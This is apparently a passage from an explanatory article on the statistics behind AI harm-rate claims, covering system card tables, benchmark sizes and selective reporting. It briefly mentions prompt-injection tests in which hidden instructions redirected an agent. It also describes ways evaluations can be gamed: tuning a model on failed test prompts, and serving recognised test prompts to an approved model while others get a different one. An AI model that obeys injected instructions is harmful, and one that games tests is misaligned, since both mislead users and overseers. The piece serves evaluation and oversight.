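| Number of harmful outputs | Exact intervals for rare harms need the count |
| Judge and its error rates | False flags can outnumber real harms |
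| Stopping rule | An evaluator who stops at a good moment makes the system look safer |
| Model version and settings | An update or a new system prompt can change the rate |
| Safeguards on or off | Filters can block harm that the model alone would produce |

A reader can't always work out the number of harmful outputs from a percentage and a sample size. In a sample of 5,000, a rate rounded to 0.0% could mean zero, one or two harmful outputs. The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.06% for zero and 0.13% for two, so the reader may not be able to tell from the rounded rate whether the system meets a 0.1% limit.

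Developers rarely publish these details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the nine described how strongly the results depended on each other.

Even exact counts can leave it unclear whether a harm rate is per prompt or per response. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that its scoring rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If the four prompts each produced one to five harmful responses and the others produced none, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

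Official guidance is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's sections on choosing a benchmark that suits the objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft describes its practices as preliminary, and adoption is voluntary. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, and it covers only automated benchmarks, so an operator who samples live traffic or hires human testers needs other guidance.

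### A table from a system card

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its table of responses to harmful requests shows that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of them through the API, the interface for developers, and to 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai. The harm rates on this test were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%.

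| Information | What Anthropic provides with the table |
|---|---|
| Unit | A response to a single prompt |
| Target population | Harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Sample size | Not given |
| Number of harmful outputs | Not given |
| Judge and its error rates | Deliberately conservative grading, no error rates |
| Stopping rule | Not given |
| Model version and settings | Final version, with extended reasoning on |
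| Safeguards | Real-time probes and later monitoring off |

Anthropic also notes that the API tests used no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), while the claude.ai tests used a nearly final one. It refers readers to an earlier system card for most of the method.

Without counts, a reader can't calculate an exact interval, but can work backwards from the margins. If ± means a 95% interval and the responses are independent, the number of responses is about

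$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\text{margin}^2}$$

This gives about 3,600 responses for the API and 28,000 for claude.ai. The table doesn't define ±, and if it means one standard error, the numbers are about 950 and 7,300. Either way, the API margin implies about an eighth as many responses as the claude.ai margin, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic tested fewer API responses or calculated that margin differently.

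At most, the table shows that when Fable 5.1 ran without its production safeguards, Anthropic's grading counted its responses as harmful for about 5.3% of the harmful test prompts through the API and about 0.5% on claude.ai.

The 5.33% failure rate doesn't support a claim about ordinary traffic, because every prompt asked for something harmful. If such prompts started 1% of the example assistant's conversations and no others led to harm, the overall harm rate would be 0.053%. If they started 2%, it would be 0.107%, above the limit. The failure rate also reflects conservative grading. Anthropic explains that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included details about safer use.

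Perfect scores are especially hard to interpret without counts. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 on claude.ai behaved appropriately in 94% (± 7%) of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 100%, reported without a margin. The margin for Fable 5.1 extends above 100%, which suggests that Anthropic used the normal approximation. The reported figures would fit 47 appropriate conversations out of 50, for which the exact interval is 83% to 99%. If Fable 5's score also came from 50 conversations, its true rate could be as low as 94%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in Fable 5's favour about 12% of the time.

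Anthropic gives counts for a test by the security company Gray Swan. An automated attacker tried to get useful information about 100 harmful topics and 100 topics with both good and bad uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful topics and two of the others. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3.0% for the harmful topics, and the 95% interval for the others is 0.2% to 7.0%. These estimates apply to this attacker on similar topics and assume its successes were independent. A more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

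OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leaves out some necessary counts. In simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended and harmful outcome 3.0% of the time under the standard rules about when to ask for the user's approval, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0%, but the table gives no sample size, so a reader can't apply the rule of three. OpenAI designed these tests to be adversarial, so they don't estimate how often the outcomes occur in normal use.

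A rate over several attempts must also be converted to a rate per attempt. In another Gray Swan test, hidden instructions in documents or web pages redirected Astra at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios. The average success rate for a single attempt could be from 0.6%, if every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, to 8.5%, if the attack always worked in some scenarios and never worked in the rest.

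### Eight public test suites

Many safety claims rest on public collections of test prompts. In a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory, Kaur calculated what a result with no failures can show on each of eight such suites. The table gives the chance of that result on five of the suites at two true harm rates.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of no harm at 1% | Chance of no harm at 0.1% |
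|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | almost zero | 12.2% |

At the 5% standard, a clean-sample test needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for 1%, and none is large enough for 0.1%. A clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on AdvBench and 0.14% on SafetyBench. Kaur suggests that developers publish these bounds, which take no extra testing, instead of reporting only that they found no harm.

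The audit covers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates and did not run any models on the suites. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The table therefore shows whether a test of that size could support a claim about harm, even if the suite itself doesn't test for harm.

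A suite can also be large enough to bound one model's harm rate but too small to compare two models. If a new version cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement, and SafetyBench has a 59.3% chance.

A larger suite would not fix unrepresentative prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, which the comparison did not cover. Without evidence linking the test prompts to real use, finding no harmful responses in the test places no limit on the harm rate for users.

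### When a clean result outweighs one failure

People often treat a single confirmed failure as much stronger evidence than a clean test. Kaur argues that this depends on the harm rates under comparison. The argument uses the likelihood ratio of a higher rate *p* to a lower rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. For *n* independent prompts, the ratios are

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n},\qquad \Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

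Here Λ₀ is the ratio after no harmful outputs, and Λ₁ is the ratio after exactly one. With 520 prompts and *r* = ½, the results favour one rate or the other by these factors:

| Rates compared | No harm in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 for the lower rate | 1.2 for the higher rate |
| 0.133% and 0.067% | 1.4 for the lower rate | 1.4 for the higher rate |
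| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 for the lower rate | 1.5 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 for the lower rate | 1.9 for the higher rate |

The clean result and the single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. The clean result is stronger above that rate and weaker below it. As the harm gets rarer, a clean result becomes almost worthless as evidence because both models would probably produce one.

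If the higher rate is 1%, however, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520. A clean result is just stronger evidence for the same conclusion. A single failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only if the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

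The crossing point also depends on the gap between the two rates:

$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

If the lower rate is a tenth of the higher one instead of half, the crossing moves from 0.13% to 0.25%. The comparison is different when the question is whether the model can produce a certain harm at all, because one confirmed failure proves that it can, while clean results can't rule it out, however many there are.

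A clean result is weaker evidence when the prompts are correlated. Suppose a suite's 520 prompts consist of groups of 25 variations on the same request, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 3.4, so the suite is only as informative as about 153 independent prompts, and the crossing rises to about 0.45%. A model with a 1% harm rate would then pass without a failure roughly 21% of the time instead of 0.5%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size this way is only an approximation.

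Attempts are even more dependent when a human or automated attacker adapts to the model's answers. A hundred attempts that build on each other count as one trial, and an independent repetition has to start again from the beginning. One such trial can still be very informative. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure then favours the model being safe by a factor of 9. Equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would favour safety by a factor of only 1.5.

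These success rates are hypothetical examples from Kaur. To estimate the first rate, a developer has to try the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds against them.

### What pass-or-fail scores leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) score safety only as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A pass-or-fail score counts a rude reply the same as a set of weapon instructions, so a reader should look for separate counts of the most serious harms.

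Yu and colleagues also object when benchmark designers call a failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. They recommend terms such as "observed frequency" and suggest combining the rate with an estimate of how often the situation occurs in real use, as in the calculation for Fable 5.1. With that estimate included, two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

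Most of the benchmarks (81%) test only for known risks with predefined prompts, and only 34% specify which risks they leave out. Finding no harm on such a benchmark is evidence only about the harms its designers thought of.

### Choosing among runs

A developer can mislead readers with accurate numbers by publishing only the best result. Suppose an assistant's harm rate is exactly at the 0.1% limit, and its developer draws five separate samples of 2,000 conversations. There is a 52% chance that at least one sample contains no harm. The developer could then truthfully report zero harmful conversations in 2,000, even though the five samples together contain ten on average.

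The same problem arises if a developer tries several judges, prompt sets or model settings and reports the combination with the lowest rate. Different settings can be legitimate, but a reader needs to know how the developer chose them. OpenAI, for example, reports several of Astra's results at maximum reasoning effort, and users who choose a lower setting may get different behaviour.

The best protection is a dated public plan, which readers can compare with the report and use to ask about any missing results. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before they decide on a release. OpenAI's deployment-simulation team similarly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

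If there is no plan, the reader should at least ask how many runs there were. If all the runs tested the same system in the same way, the reader can pool their counts. If the operator may instead choose the best of five clean-sample tests, each test needs 4,603 conversations rather than 2,995 to keep the overall risk of false acceptance at 5%.

### Tuning on the test set

Suppose a model fails 25 of 500 test prompts, and its developer trains it on those 25 until it passes them all. The new score of 0 in 500 is accurate, but the model may still fail on similar prompts it wasn't trained on. Testing it on prompts held back from everyone who trains the model can reveal this. If the model fails 20 of 500 held-back prompts from the same source, and its true failure rate is the same on both sets, the chance of such an uneven split is only about 1 in a million.

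The held-back set must be large enough to reveal the problem. If the true failure rate were 4%, a set of 50 prompts would show no failures 13% of the time. The prompts also have to stay secret, because developers can train on them once they become public. Kaur therefore proposes that independent bodies keep these prompt sets and control access to them.

In its jailbreak resistance tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that had not supplied any training data. It built several other tests after Astra's training was complete. Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The benchmark measured ability rather than harm, but the same check works for harm rates.

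Choosing prompts that an older model failed can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose two models are equally safe on a set of 1,000 prompts. Each fails 100, and 50 of those failures are on the same prompts. If the evaluator tests only the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model fails all of them and the new one fails 50. OpenAI warns that earlier models have lower refusal rates on its jailbreak prompts because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to choose prompts without regard to either model's results.

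### Testing one model and serving another

A reported rate may describe a different system from the one people use. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests, one model's harm rate was 11 times as high through the API without a system prompt as on claude.ai. A business that builds its own product on the API should not rely on the claude.ai figure. OpenAI notes that some published results for Astra came from a special access level called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration.

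A developer can also test the wrong configuration by accident. A misconfiguration led OpenAI to revise Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after publishing them. Readers should therefore check the change log and note which version of the report they cite.

An outsider can test statistically whether two interfaces seem to serve the same model. One method is to send both the same prompt many times, asking for a one-word answer such as a random number from 1 to 10. If one interface answers "seven" 60% of the time and the other 50%, about 385 requests to each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% takes about 37,000 conversations from each version, because harmful outputs are so rare.

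For longer answers, the evaluator can use a permutation test:

1. Send the same set of prompts to both interfaces.
2. Give each answer a score, such as its length, and calculate the difference between the two averages.
3. For each prompt, randomly decide whether to swap the two answers, then recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat the swapping 999 times.

If 9 of the 999 repetitions give a difference at least as large as the original one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%, because the original result counts as one of the thousand. An evaluator who wants to keep checking as new outputs arrive can instead use the betting test by Richter and colleagues.

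Both interfaces must use the same system prompt and sampling settings, since a different temperature could also produce a significant result. If the tested version is no longer available, the evaluator needs answers saved at the time of the original test. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the approved model and serve everyone else a different one, so the prompts should look like ordinary traffic.

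A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the models are identical. The evaluator should state in advance how large a difference the test is meant to detect, and include rare kinds of prompts in case the models differ only on those.
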